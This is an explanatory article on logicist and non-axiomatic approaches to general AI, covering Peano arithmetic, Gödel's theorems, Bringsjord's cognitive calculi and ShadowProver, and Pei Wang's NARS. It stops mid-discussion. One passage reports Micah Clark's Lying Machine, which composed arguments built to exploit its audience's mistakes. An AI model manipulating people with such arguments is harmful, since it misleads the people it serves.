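# Logicist and non-axiomatic approaches to general artificial intelligence

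## Axioms, proofs and Peano Arithmetic

Logicist artificial intelligence is the programme of building agents whose actions follow from automated reasoning over formulas in a formal logic. Its main advocate is now Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which holds that a generally intelligent machine should reach its conclusions by formal proof and argument, and base its mathematics on axiom systems such as Peano Arithmetic. Pei Wang of Temple University disagrees, arguing that a machine working in the world never has enough knowledge, time or memory, so none of its beliefs should have a permanently fixed truth value. Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on that principle, so evidence supports each of its beliefs to a degree and further evidence can revise any of them. Much of the argument between the two camps depends on a few terms, especially "axiom",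 that are used loosely outside mathematical logic but have exact meanings within it.

### Formal systems

A formal language is a set of symbols with a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are formulas. The language of arithmetic has a constant 0, a symbol S for "successor" (the next number), +, ×, and < for "less than". It also has the usual logical signs: =, ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀x (for every x) and ∃x (there is an x). It has no digits, so the number 2 is written SS0, the successor of the successor of zero. Strings of this kind are called numerals. The language is first-order, meaning that its variables range over numbers, not over sets or properties of numbers. A sentence is a formula with no free variables (variables not bound by ∀ or ∃), so it is true or false once its symbols have been given meanings.

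*Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck, 2022) defines a theory as any set of formulas in such a language, and its axioms as the members of that set. An axiom is a statement that the system uses without proof and never revises, and it need not be obvious or even true. An inference rule allows one formula to be derived from others; the best-known rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and a theorem is the last formula in such a list. When logicians say that a theory "proves" a sentence, they mean only that a proof exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

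According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system must also have an algorithm that decides whether a given formula is an axiom, and another that decides whether a given step follows the rules. A machine can therefore check any finished proof, but this does not mean it can find one.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent theory proves everything and is useless. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. It is decidable if some algorithm determines, for every sentence, whether the sentence is a theorem. A complete formal system is also decidable, because a computer can list its proofs until it finds one of the sentence or its negation.

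"Complete" has a different meaning when applied to logics instead of theories. A model of a theory is an interpretation of its symbols that makes all its axioms true. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic is complete in the sense that the sentences provable in a theory are exactly those true in all its models. A practical way to show that a sentence has no proof in a theory is therefore to describe one model of the theory in which the sentence is false.

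### Monotonic and non-monotonic reasoning

Classical proof is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove conclusions. If a set of premises Σ yields a conclusion φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ still yields φ, because the original proof is still valid when the new premises go unused.

Unlike a mathematical proof, everyday reasoning often leads to conclusions that new information can overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the standard example. Someone who knows that birds usually fly and hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, although both premises are still true. Logicians have built many formal systems that behave this way. Some also deal with conflicting information, which classical logic handles badly because any statement follows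 from a contradiction. Suppose there are three reports: "p and q", "not p, and q", and "s". A cautious reasoner can split them into the largest groups that are free of contradiction and accept only what follows from every group. Here there are two groups, each containing s and one of the conflicting reports, so the reasoner accepts q and s but neither p nor its negation. If a fourth report contradicts s, the reasoner no longer accepts s.

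A non-monotonic logic can still be axiomatic. Many non-monotonic logics keep a core of hard facts that function as axioms, and when a default conclusion such as "Tweety flies" contradicts a hard fact, the hard fact always overrides it. Premises can also be revised in a monotonic logic. Monotonicity means only that adding premises never removes a theorem, and removing an axiom may lose theorems in any logic.

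### The axioms of Peano Arithmetic

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Heck's version has seven single axioms and a schema.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | ∀x ¬(Sx = 0) | Zero is not the successor of any number. |
| Successor | ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y) | Different numbers have different successors. |
| Addition, base | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | Adding zero to a number leaves it as it was. |
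| Addition, step | ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | Adding the number after y gives the number after x + y. |
| Multiplication, base | ∀x (x × 0 = 0) | Any number times zero is zero. |
| Multiplication, step | ∀x∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x) | Multiplying by the number after y adds one more x. |
| Order | ∀x∀y (x < y ↔ ∃z (y = Sz + x)) | x is less than y exactly when some number other than zero, added to x, makes y. |
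| Induction schema | (A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(Sx))) → ∀x A(x) | If zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. |

The induction schema is a template that produces an axiom when any formula of the language is put in place of A. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, though a computer can easily check whether a given sentence fits the template. A template is necessary because a first-order language cannot express "for every property" in a single sentence. Presentations differ slightly. For example, Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes x + 1 for Sx and omits the order axiom, since one can treat < as an abbreviation.

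### A worked example: 0 + x = x

The addition-base axiom states that x + 0 = x. Proving 0 + x = x, with the zero on the left, requires induction.

For any particular number, no induction is necessary. Take 2:

0 + SS0 = S(0 + S0) = SS(0 + 0) = SS0

The first two equalities use the addition-step axiom and the last uses the addition-base axiom. The same method works for 3 or a million, with one use of the addition-step axiom for each S in the numeral. So for each n, there is a proof of 0 + n = n.

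Replacing PA's induction schema with a single weaker axiom, that every number except zero is the successor of something, gives Robinson arithmetic, or Q, named after the logician Raphael Robinson. Heck states that Q does not prove the general sentence ∀x (0 + x = x) and leaves the argument as an exercise. One way to show this is to build a model of Q in which the sentence is false.

The model consists of the ordinary numbers, with their usual arithmetic, and two extra objects, a and b. Each extra object is its own successor, so Sa = a and Sb = b. For addition, x + a = b and x + b = a for every x, while a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary number n. The addition-step axiom still holds. With a in place of y, for instance, it requires x + Sa = S(x + a), and both sides equal b because Sa = a and Sb = b. For multiplication, anything times zero is zero, and a × n = b and b × n = a for every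 ordinary n from 1 upwards. For every x, x × a = a and x × b = b, except that a × a = b and b × b = a. With < defined by the order axiom, every axiom of Q holds. But 0 + a = b, and b is not a, so the general sentence is false in this model and Q does not prove it.

Two is the smallest number of extra objects that works. If a were the only one, it would have to be its own successor, and the addition-step axiom would then make 0 + a its own successor too. No object other than a would be its own successor, so 0 + a would equal a and the sentence would be true.

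PA has a short proof. Let A(x) be the formula 0 + x = x.

1. A(0) is the sentence 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the addition-base axiom.
2. Suppose A(x), that is, 0 + x = x. The addition-step axiom gives 0 + Sx = S(0 + x), and by the supposition the right side is Sx. So 0 + Sx = Sx, which is A(Sx).
3. The induction axiom for this formula then gives ∀x (0 + x = x).

That induction axiom is false in the model with a and b. Zero has the property, and so does the object after any that has it, but no number of steps from zero reaches a. Heck uses the theorem as the base case of a further induction, which proves that x + y = y + x for all numbers x and y.

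### A scale of arithmetical systems

Presburger arithmetic is a weak theory of the natural numbers, with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that it is complete and decidable. The proof uses a procedure that turns any sentence of the language into an equivalent one without ∀ or ∃, which calculation can then settle. Hibbard notes that the language allows multiplication of a variable by a constant but not of two variables, so many truths about numbers cannot be expressed in it.

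Robinson's Q has multiplication but lacks induction. It does not prove that addition is commutative, or that no number is its own successor. Presburger arithmetic is complete and proves both, so each theory on the "scale" does not always include the one below it. But Q proves every true equation and inequality between particular numbers. It also proves every true sentence of the form "there is a number with property P", where a finite calculation can check whether a given number has P. This is enough for Gödel's first theorem to apply.

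Primitive Recursive Arithmetic (PRA) lies between Q and PA in strength. It allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers (∀ and ∃), but is sufficient for reasoning about the syntax of formal systems. PA proves the familiar laws of arithmetic and the unique factorisation of numbers into primes, but it cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequences now named after him always reach zero, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this.

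Second-order arithmetic adds variables for properties of numbers, along with axioms stating that each suitable formula defines a property. It covers all of ordinary analysis and algebra. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) goes further and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PA has the same proof-theoretic strength as ZFC without the axiom that infinite sets exist.

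Alfred Tarski showed that the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is complete and decidable. The corresponding theory of the whole numbers is undecidable, so a larger domain does not always make a theory less decidable.

### The theorems of Gödel and Church

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, states that for any consistent formal system F that contains or interprets Q, there is a sentence in the language of F that F neither proves nor refutes.

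The proof begins by assigning a code number to every formula and every list of formulas. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a relation between numbers, and the language of arithmetic can express it. From it Gödel obtained a formula Prov(y), true when the formula with code y has a proof in F. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence

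G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)

where ⌜G⌝ is the numeral for the code of G. Suppose F proved G. Then F would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), because a system containing Q proves every true statement that a proof of some particular formula exists. By the equivalence it would prove ¬G too, and so be inconsistent.

Suppose instead that F proved ¬G. F would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. A consistent theory can do this. For example, Q with the added axiom ∃x (x = Sx) is consistent, as the model with a and b shows, even though Q proves of each particular number that it is not its own successor. Gödel therefore also assumed that F does not prove such a combination of statements, a condition he named ω-consistency. Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

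The theorem concerns provability within a particular system. If F is consistent, G is true but cannot be proved in F. Adding G to F as a new axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns consistency. Let Cons(F) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = S0⌝), which is true exactly when F has no proof that zero equals one. If F is a consistent formal system containing enough elementary arithmetic, F does not prove Cons(F). The standard proofs need roughly the strength of PRA, more than the first theorem demands. They also need Prov to satisfy three conditions, the standard form of which comes from Martin Löb:

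- If F proves A, then F proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
- F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝).
- F proves that if A and A → B both have proofs, so does B.

Without these conditions, the theorem can fail. Rosser devised a provability formula that is true of exactly the same sentences as Prov whenever F is consistent, but a system that uses it in place of Prov can prove its own "consistency". The theorem also allows a system's consistency to be proved from outside the system. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA does not prove.

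In the same year Alonzo Church proved that first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm determines, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid (provable from no axioms). One proof uses the fact that no consistent theory containing Q is decidable. Q has finitely many axioms, which can be joined into a single sentence, so B is a theorem of Q exactly when "if the axioms of Q, then B" is valid. An algorithm for validity would therefore decide Q, which is impossible. A program that lists all proofs will still eventually find one for any valid sentence, but it may search forever if the sentence is not valid.

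### Three senses of "resting on axioms"

A reasoning system can rest on axioms in the sense that it holds certain beliefs as premises and never revises them. A program that stores the axioms of PA and derives theorems from them is an example. NARS is non-axiomatic in the sense that it has no such unrevisable beliefs.

A system may also rest on fixed inference rules. The same assumption can sometimes be written as either an axiom or a rule. For example, PA keeps exactly the same theorems if its induction schema is replaced with a rule that infers ∀x A(x) once A(0) and ∀x (A(x) → A(Sx)) have been proved. A designer who claims that a machine has no axioms may only have moved them into its rules, so it is fair to ask whether the machine can revise those rules. NARS also has fixed rules, but it can revise the conclusions they yield.

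Finally, a system's designers may use axioms to describe it. Logicians distinguish the object level, what a system believes or proves, from the meta level, what people state and prove about the system. The two can differ greatly in strength. For example, the argument above that Q proves 0 + n = n for each n used induction on n, although Q has no induction axioms. Heck calls such reasoning "external" induction, because it takes place in the language of the mathematician discussing Q. In the same way, a designer can use ordinary mathematics, including PA, to prove that a program will halt or that its numbers stay between 0 and 1, even if the program contains no axioms of arithmetic. Whether a generally intelligent machine needs PA is therefore a separate question from whether its designers need it.

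## The case for building intelligence on formal proof

### From the Logic Theorist to cognitive calculi

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program they had designed to prove theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. It worked in the propositional calculus, the part of logic that has "not", "and" and "if … then" but no quantifiers. One theorem it proved was contraposition: if p → q, then ¬q → ¬p. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, connects the program with an older idea. Gottlob Frege's logic had made the notion of a mathematical proof exact, and many logicians wondered whether all thinking could take the same form.

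John McCarthy, who also attended the Dartmouth conference, held to that idea for the rest of his career. AI researchers came to call its supporters logicists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* explains that the label does not commit them to the logicism of Frege and Russell, who wanted to derive mathematics from logic.

Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott's 1985 AI textbook used first-order logic throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, they used it to represent bowling balls in the chapter on vision and phrases such as "the red block" in the chapter on language. Two years later McDermott published "A Critique of Pure Reason", an attack on the logicist position. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing the paper, listed McDermott himself among the logicists.

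Most AI research later moved to statistical methods. In *The logicist manifesto*, Bringsjord (2008) responded that logic-based AI should become its own field, entirely separate from neural networks. Belle also defends logic in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, but sees promise in neuro-symbolic learning, which combines logic with neural networks.

Bringsjord's current work uses logics that he calls cognitive calculi, which have operators for mental verbs such as "knows" and "believes". He and Konstantine Arkoudas built the first one and used it to model the false-belief task, in which a child must predict that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in its old place. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) notes that this calculus had no operators for obligation and relied on an older proof system, Athena. The current deductive calculus, DCEC, has such operators,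 and the group wrote its own prover for it, ShadowProver.

### Agents, arguments and proofs

AI textbooks commonly define an artificial agent as something that computes a function from percepts (what it senses) to actions. In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024) accept this definition and add that a logicist agent computes the function by automated reasoning. Software first turns each percept into a formula. A prover then derives further formulas from that one and those the agent has stored. When a derived formula describes an action, lower-level software translates it into commands for a motor or a screen. For instance, the researchers' robot PERI.2 stores one puzzle clue as a formula meaning that it believes a blue square is at location 1, 2, 4 or 5.

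Every action is therefore the conclusion of reasoning that a machine has checked, and the group describes the correctness of its agents' actions as "invariably proved". That guarantee covers only the reasoning, so if the vision software turns an orange sphere into a formula about a blue cube, the agent can reason correctly and still do the wrong thing.

The group uses "argument" for any chain of steps that follow stated inference rules. Some of those rules may be inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. A proof is an argument in which every rule is deductive and the premises come from a set identified beforehand, which in mathematics is an axiom system such as PA.

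Trevor Bench-Capon and Paul Dunne separate proof from argument more sharply, writing in 2007 that "Proof is demonstration whereas argument is persuasion." Bringsjord and colleagues reject this and side with Gottfried Leibniz, who hoped that people would one day settle their disputes by calculation. They require the steps of an argument, including inductive ones, to be explicit enough for a machine to check.

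One of their examples is about a cup of coffee. Bertram comes into the kitchen in the morning and finds a cappuccino at his place. He knows that if Abigail had made it, it would be on the table, and he concludes that she did:

- OnTable(cup)
- Prepared(abigail, cup) → OnTable(cup)
- Therefore Prepared(abigail, cup)

This is abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. A machine can confirm that the argument fits the abductive template, but the conclusion may still be false, because somebody else could have made the coffee. The template can also produce contradictions. Suppose that everything with property R has property S, and everything without R has property T. If an object has both S and T, applying the template to S yields that the object has R, and applying it to T yields that it does not. The group is still working on a version without this defect. A successful check therefore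 means much less for an inductive argument than for a proof. It confirms that the steps follow the rules in both cases, but it confirms that the conclusion is true if the premises are only in the case of a proof.

### The deductive cognitive calculus

DCEC stands for "deontic cognitive event calculus". "Deontic" means concerned with obligation, and the event calculus is an older first-order notation for events and their effects. *Cognitive Calculi*, a page from Bringsjord's RAIR Lab, describes how to make such a calculus from an ordinary logic. An ordinary logic has a language, a set of inference rules and a semantics that gives the formulas their meanings. The designer adds operators for mental verbs to the language, along with a way to write that one formula is provable from others, then deletes the semantics and adds inference rules for the new operators.

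Each term in DCEC has a sort, or type, so the grammar rules out formulas in which, for example, a moment believes something. The sorts are agents, action types, events, actions (a kind of event), moments and fluents. A fluent is a condition that can change over time, such as a door being open. The formula happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at moment t, and holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at t. Other formulas state that an event starts or ends a fluent. For example, if Mary opens a door at noon and nothing closes it in the next hour, the event calculus implies that the door is open at one o'clock.

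The operators are **P** (perceives), **K** (knows), **B** (believes), **D** (desires), **I** (intends), **S** (says), **C** (it is common knowledge that) and **O** (ought). K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ. **O** also takes a condition, so it can express that a should do something at a certain time if φ holds. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses this form because the unconditional "ought" of standard deontic logic leads to known contradictions.

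Since φ can be any formula, operators can be nested. In a dinner-party example from *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), the group's software proved that a guest, Robert, believes that his host believes that Robert believes the host is wealthy. It found the proofs about these beliefs in roughly 0.9 seconds.

DCEC has the usual rules for logical terms such as "and", "if … then" and "for every", plus rules for its operators. The table shows four of the operator rules. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from the premises Γ.

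| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | From K(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer K(a, t₂, φ) | An agent that knows some premises knows whatever follows from them, then and later. |
| Perception | C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)) | It is common knowledge that if an agent perceives something, the agent knows it. |
| Truth | From K(a, t, φ), infer φ | Whatever an agent knows is true. |
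| Speech | From S(s, h, t, φ), infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)) | If a speaker tells a hearer something, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it. |

Under the rule for speech, the hearer does not automatically believe what the speaker said. The rule for consequences makes a much stronger assumption, that an agent that knows the axioms of PA also knows every theorem of PA, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. In a working system, the agent can use only the consequences that its prover finds.

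The rules for perception and truth together imply that agents never misperceive anything. If Alice perceives a blue cube on the table, she knows that it is there, and if she knows it, it is there. If Bob looks at the same spot and perceives an orange sphere, the same rules imply that an orange sphere is there. Given that one object cannot be both, DCEC yields a contradiction, from which every formula follows. Bringsjord and colleagues use such a disagreement to show why deductive logic is not enough. Their inductive calculus, IDCEC, lets perception support a belief that is strong but not certain.

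In DCEC, the meaning of the knowledge operator **K** comes entirely from the rules for deriving formulas that contain it and for drawing conclusions from them, an approach known as proof-theoretic semantics. In the standard semantics for such operators, "Alice knows φ" is true when φ is true in every possible world compatible with Alice's information, but DCEC has no possible worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord kept the ordinary semantics for formulas without mental operators, while the 2024 paper describes the calculi as having no model theory at all.

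If a calculus has no models, logicians cannot use one to show what the calculus cannot prove, as they did for Robinson's Q, or to show that its rules never lead to a contradiction.

### How ShadowProver works

Programmers had two established ways to automate a logic with operators like these. They could treat "knows" as an ordinary first-order predicate, which is fast but can lead to contradictions when a prover replaces one name for a thing with another. Or they could describe the logic's rules in first-order logic and run a first-order prover on that description, which is accurate but can be extremely slow.

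ShadowProver instead alternates between running SNARK, a standard first-order prover, and applying the rules for the operators. Before each call to SNARK, it replaces each formula that begins with an operator by a meaningless symbol, called its "shadow". SNARK has no access to the original formula, so it cannot make a forbidden swap inside it.

Given the premises K(alice, t, p) and p → q, ShadowProver replaces the first with a symbol, say A. SNARK cannot derive q from A and p → q, so ShadowProver applies the truth rule to the original formula, which adds p to the premises. On the next call, SNARK derives q by modus ponens.

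### The scary dog

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the reach of the calculus with an argument that a dog called Rover is scary. It has three premises:

1. David, a trainer, knows that there are scary properties which some dogs have, and that any dog with one of them is itself scary.
2. David knows that prominent muscles are a scary property, and so are long, large incisors.
3. David perceives that Rover, a dog, has prominent muscles and large incisors.

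Besides a variable for dogs, this argument has one for properties, which first-order logic does not allow, and it attributes a property, being scary, to other properties. That makes it third-order. The general claim in the first premise could take this form, with X standing for any property and d for any object:

∀X ∀d ((ScaryProperty(X) ∧ Dog(d) ∧ X(d)) → Scary(d))

By the perception rule, David knows that Rover has prominent muscles. The truth rule then removes "David knows that" from everything he knows, which leaves the general claim and the facts that prominent muscles are a scary property and that Rover has them. Substituting "has prominent muscles" for X and Rover for d gives Scary(rover). The rule for consequences would also let us derive that David knows Rover is scary. The incisors are unnecessary because one scary property is enough.

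ShadowProver found such an argument and verified it. The group stresses that no algorithm can decide every question of this kind, and that second-order logic is not even semi-decidable, so no program can list all its valid sentences. That second result concerns truth in all standard models, which cognitive calculi do not use. If a calculus has only deductive rules that a machine can check, a program can still list its proofs, as in first-order logic. The search may take far too long, so the group sets a time limit.

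The example is good evidence that everyday speech refers to properties of properties, but weaker evidence that a reasoner needs third-order logic. A first-order program could represent the trait "prominent muscles" as an object, store the rule that any dog with a scary trait is scary, and reach the same conclusion in about as many steps. The example therefore doesn't illustrate the best argument for third-order logic, which is that some theorems have vastly shorter proofs in it.

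### What formal proof offers

Logicists value proof mainly because people and other programs can check it. Bringsjord and colleagues contrast their agents with Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 to help scientists. Galactica could write whole papers with little prompting, but some of their references were fictional. The group proposes attaching a checkable argument to everything an AI system asserts. This requirement concerns a system's output, so a neural network that supplied a valid formal proof with its answer would also meet it.

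Proofs can also explain why an answer is correct. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers the contestant the remaining door. Most people would stay with their original choice, but switching wins twice as often. A machine that only answered "switch" would leave them puzzled, whereas a proof by cases shows them why it is right. If the prize is behind the door they first picked, switching loses, but if it is behind either of the other two, the host has to leave that door closed and switching wins.

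People are easily persuaded by bad arguments. In the Monty Hall game, the host uses knowledge of where the prize is to choose which door to open. One fallacy overlooks this by comparing the game to a bet on one of three evenly matched horses. If one of the other two goes lame by chance, the remaining horses have even odds, and there is no reason to change the bet. Micah Clark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, built a program in 2010 called the Lying Machine, which modelled the mistakes its audience was likely to make and composed arguments to exploit them. In his experiments, people found its arguments credible and persuasive even alongside valid rebuttals. A convincing explanation may still be wrong, which strengthens the case for having a machine check it.

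The horse fallacy also illustrates the logicists' argument from expressive power. The correct solution depends on what the host knows, so a language that can't express "the host knows" omits a necessary fact. Moral reasoning often depends on intentions as well. The doctrine of double effect permits some harmful actions if the harm is an unintended side effect and the benefit sufficiently outweighs it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expressed this doctrine in DCEC and ran it on trolley problems that psychologists had used with human subjects. To test whether one effect is a means to another, the program removes every premise that mentions the things involved in the first effect. For example, if a stone breaks a window, removing the stone leaves the window whole, so throwing the stone counts as a means.

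They acknowledge that this test is imperfect. They also left out the condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Their test of intention is also weak because it is satisfied when the prover cannot derive that the agent intends the harm, which may happen only because the premises about the agent are incomplete.

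### Intelligence as the ability to justify answers

Bringsjord goes further and makes justification part of intelligence itself. In 2023 he, Govindarajulu and James Oswald published a theory of "universal cognitive intelligence", intended to cover all agents with cognitive abilities. *通用认知智能*, a Chinese repost of their chapter, includes its opening test. A mathematics teacher asks whether φ follows from ¬(φ → ψ) and wants a proof along with the answer. It does follow:

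1. Suppose that φ is false.
2. Suppose also that φ is true. This contradicts the first supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction, so ψ follows.
3. Since supposing φ led to ψ, we have φ → ψ. But the teacher's premise was ¬(φ → ψ).
4. The supposition that φ is false has therefore led to a contradiction, so φ is true.

A student who guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, so a proof is far better evidence that the student understands the question.

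The theory builds on a measure called Λ (lambda). Bringsjord and Govindarajulu contrast it with Giulio Tononi's Φ in *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness*. Φ measures phenomenal consciousness, or what experience feels like, while Λ measures cognitive consciousness, which involves states such as knowing and believing.

Bringsjord (2025), in *Variegated Common Sense Versus the Science of Universal Intelligence*, draws on the theory to give an account of common sense, and contrasts this account with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter score an agent by the reward it can expect across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Bringsjord imagines aliens who offer to solve humanity's biggest problems in exchange for immediate access to the entire world, including its computer systems. The UN Secretary-General has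 an hour to decide. Bringsjord argues that Legg and Hutter's theory would be nearly useless to the Secretary-General, while his own could produce a reasoned recommendation.

The story suits his theory because nobody can test the aliens' offer before accepting it, so the decision has to rest on reasons. But a chess program that wins every game is good at chess even if it cannot justify its moves. Requiring justification makes most sense where people cannot easily test the answers. A definition of intelligence also does not show that an agent needs proofs to find the right answers.

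### McDermott's critique and the replies

The logicist position that McDermott criticised in 1987 holds that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, and that researchers should write this knowledge down as formulas before they write the programs. The programs would then reach many of their conclusions by deduction. McDermott had come to doubt both the reliance on deduction and the plan to write the knowledge down first.

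A critic of the logic approach wrote, "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions." For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it came to be empty has not deduced the cause. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a reply in McCarthy's files, answers that what matters is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out. A person who has never studied geometry may see intuitively that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Geometry turned that intuition into a deduction, which machines can use. The reply predicts that common-sense physics can be formalized in the same way, after years of slow work.

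McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) concede that the soda-cup inference involves more than deduction, but insist that deduction is an essential part of it. They similarly hold that an agent can come close to proving that a plan will work within a model of the situation, but needs other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits the world.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott and explained why deduction is a poor guide to thinking. Almost everything that follows from a set of beliefs is useless to know. An agent's goals determine which conclusions are worth drawing, so two agents with the same beliefs could behave intelligently or stupidly depending on their motives. Doyle still thought researchers should write a formal specification before a program, provided the specification covered an agent's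 preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

Logicists could also turn to non-monotonic logic, which can withdraw conclusions when new facts arrive, but McDermott had found a problem there too. In a well-known puzzle, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots Fred. A simple non-monotonic logic assumes that conditions persist unless something changes them. It allows the expected ending, in which Fred dies, but also one in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each ending breaks the assumption of persistence once, so the logic provides no basis for choosing between them. McCarthy reported that his group had found two solutions within months, by giving priority to earlier events.

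The logicists had less to offer on writing down common sense. McCarthy admitted that nobody had recorded what people know in a form independent of how they use it, because no formalism was general enough. He gave the example of measuring a building's height by dropping a barometer from it. The formula for falling objects is simple, but it takes common sense to select it and determine what to time.

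Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. When they built expert systems, they found that textbooks lacked much of the necessary knowledge, and that experts noticed the gaps only when they saw a program make mistakes. Researchers therefore had to repeatedly write down some knowledge, test it in a program and revise it. Bobrow and Stefik also doubted that putting facts about geometry and materials in the same language would be enough to reveal whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. Deduction determines only which steps are allowed, so something else has to guide the search. They wanted to keep logic for showing that a line of reasoning is sound, but use other methods to find it.

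McCarthy replied to such critics that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that was not "just logic in disguise". He predicted that anyone who tried to express general common-sense knowledge in a new formalism would end up reintroducing most of logic. That prediction does not apply to large language models, which have no such formalism. Bringsjord and colleagues describe these models as having no formulas or inference rules, and object to them for that reason.

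Bringsjord's calculi partly answer the complaint about deduction, because they include inductive rules and graded beliefs. They do much less to answer the complaint that common sense is too hard to write down, which projects such as Cyc have spent decades trying to do by hand. In the scary-dog example, ShadowProver received the premise that prominent muscles make a dog scary. It needed only a few steps to prove that Rover is scary, but it had no way to discover what makes a dog scary. In the trolley problems, the programmers supplied numbers for how good or bad each outcome was.

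## The case for reasoning without axioms

Pei Wang defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient ...". He wants a machine that can cope even when, for example, nobody has told it what makes a dog scary. He has used this definition since 1995 and derives most of the design of NARS from it, including its lack of axioms.

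### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem when it has a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it can run that procedure. A pocket calculator has both for multiplication. People often lack one or the other and still manage reasonably well, and Wang thinks "intelligence" means this ability.

His definition sets three requirements for a system. It must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory, so it has to manage how it uses them. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment, even when it is busy, and a correct answer loses value the later it comes. It must also be open to any task. Designers may restrict the form of its input, such as the language it reads, but not the content. The system has to respond sensibly even when someone tells it something that contradicts its beliefs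 or asks for something it has never learned to do.

Openness most clearly separates Wang from Herbert Simon, who had already described human decisions as rational within limits of information and time. Wang's definition excludes systems that get by on limited resources by accepting only the tasks they can already handle.

Wang assumes that a system has too little knowledge and time when a task arrives. He argues that finishing the task doesn't contradict this, because the assumption describes the system's overall situation, in which some tasks will be easy. The system still can't rely on ready-made procedures. It also can't treat any answer as final, because it has skipped some possibilities for lack of time and the future may not resemble the past.

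Wang also uses "adaptation" in a special sense. The changes must occur within one system's lifetime and in response to its own experience, so the evolution of a species does not count. They must also be reasonable in light of past experience, but they need not succeed. An animal that stores little food after many mild winters has adapted, even if the next winter is harsh and it starves. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, such as instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines. He accepts that fixed abilities are often better, because an instinct is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable environment, nothing works. Intelligence is useful between these extremes, where things change slowly enough for the past to be a guide.

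### Does success count?

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on this definition in 2020. Wang had proposed judging definitions by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, argues that Wang's definition is not exact, because "adapt to its environment" implies nothing by itself about beliefs, actions or tasks, and readers learn what "insufficient" means only from the two and a half pages of explanation that follow. Stone is right that the sentence alone is inexact, since a thermostat is finite and responds to its surroundings in real time, and only the explanation rules it out. But the explanation is fairly precise, so a longer definition would solve the problem.

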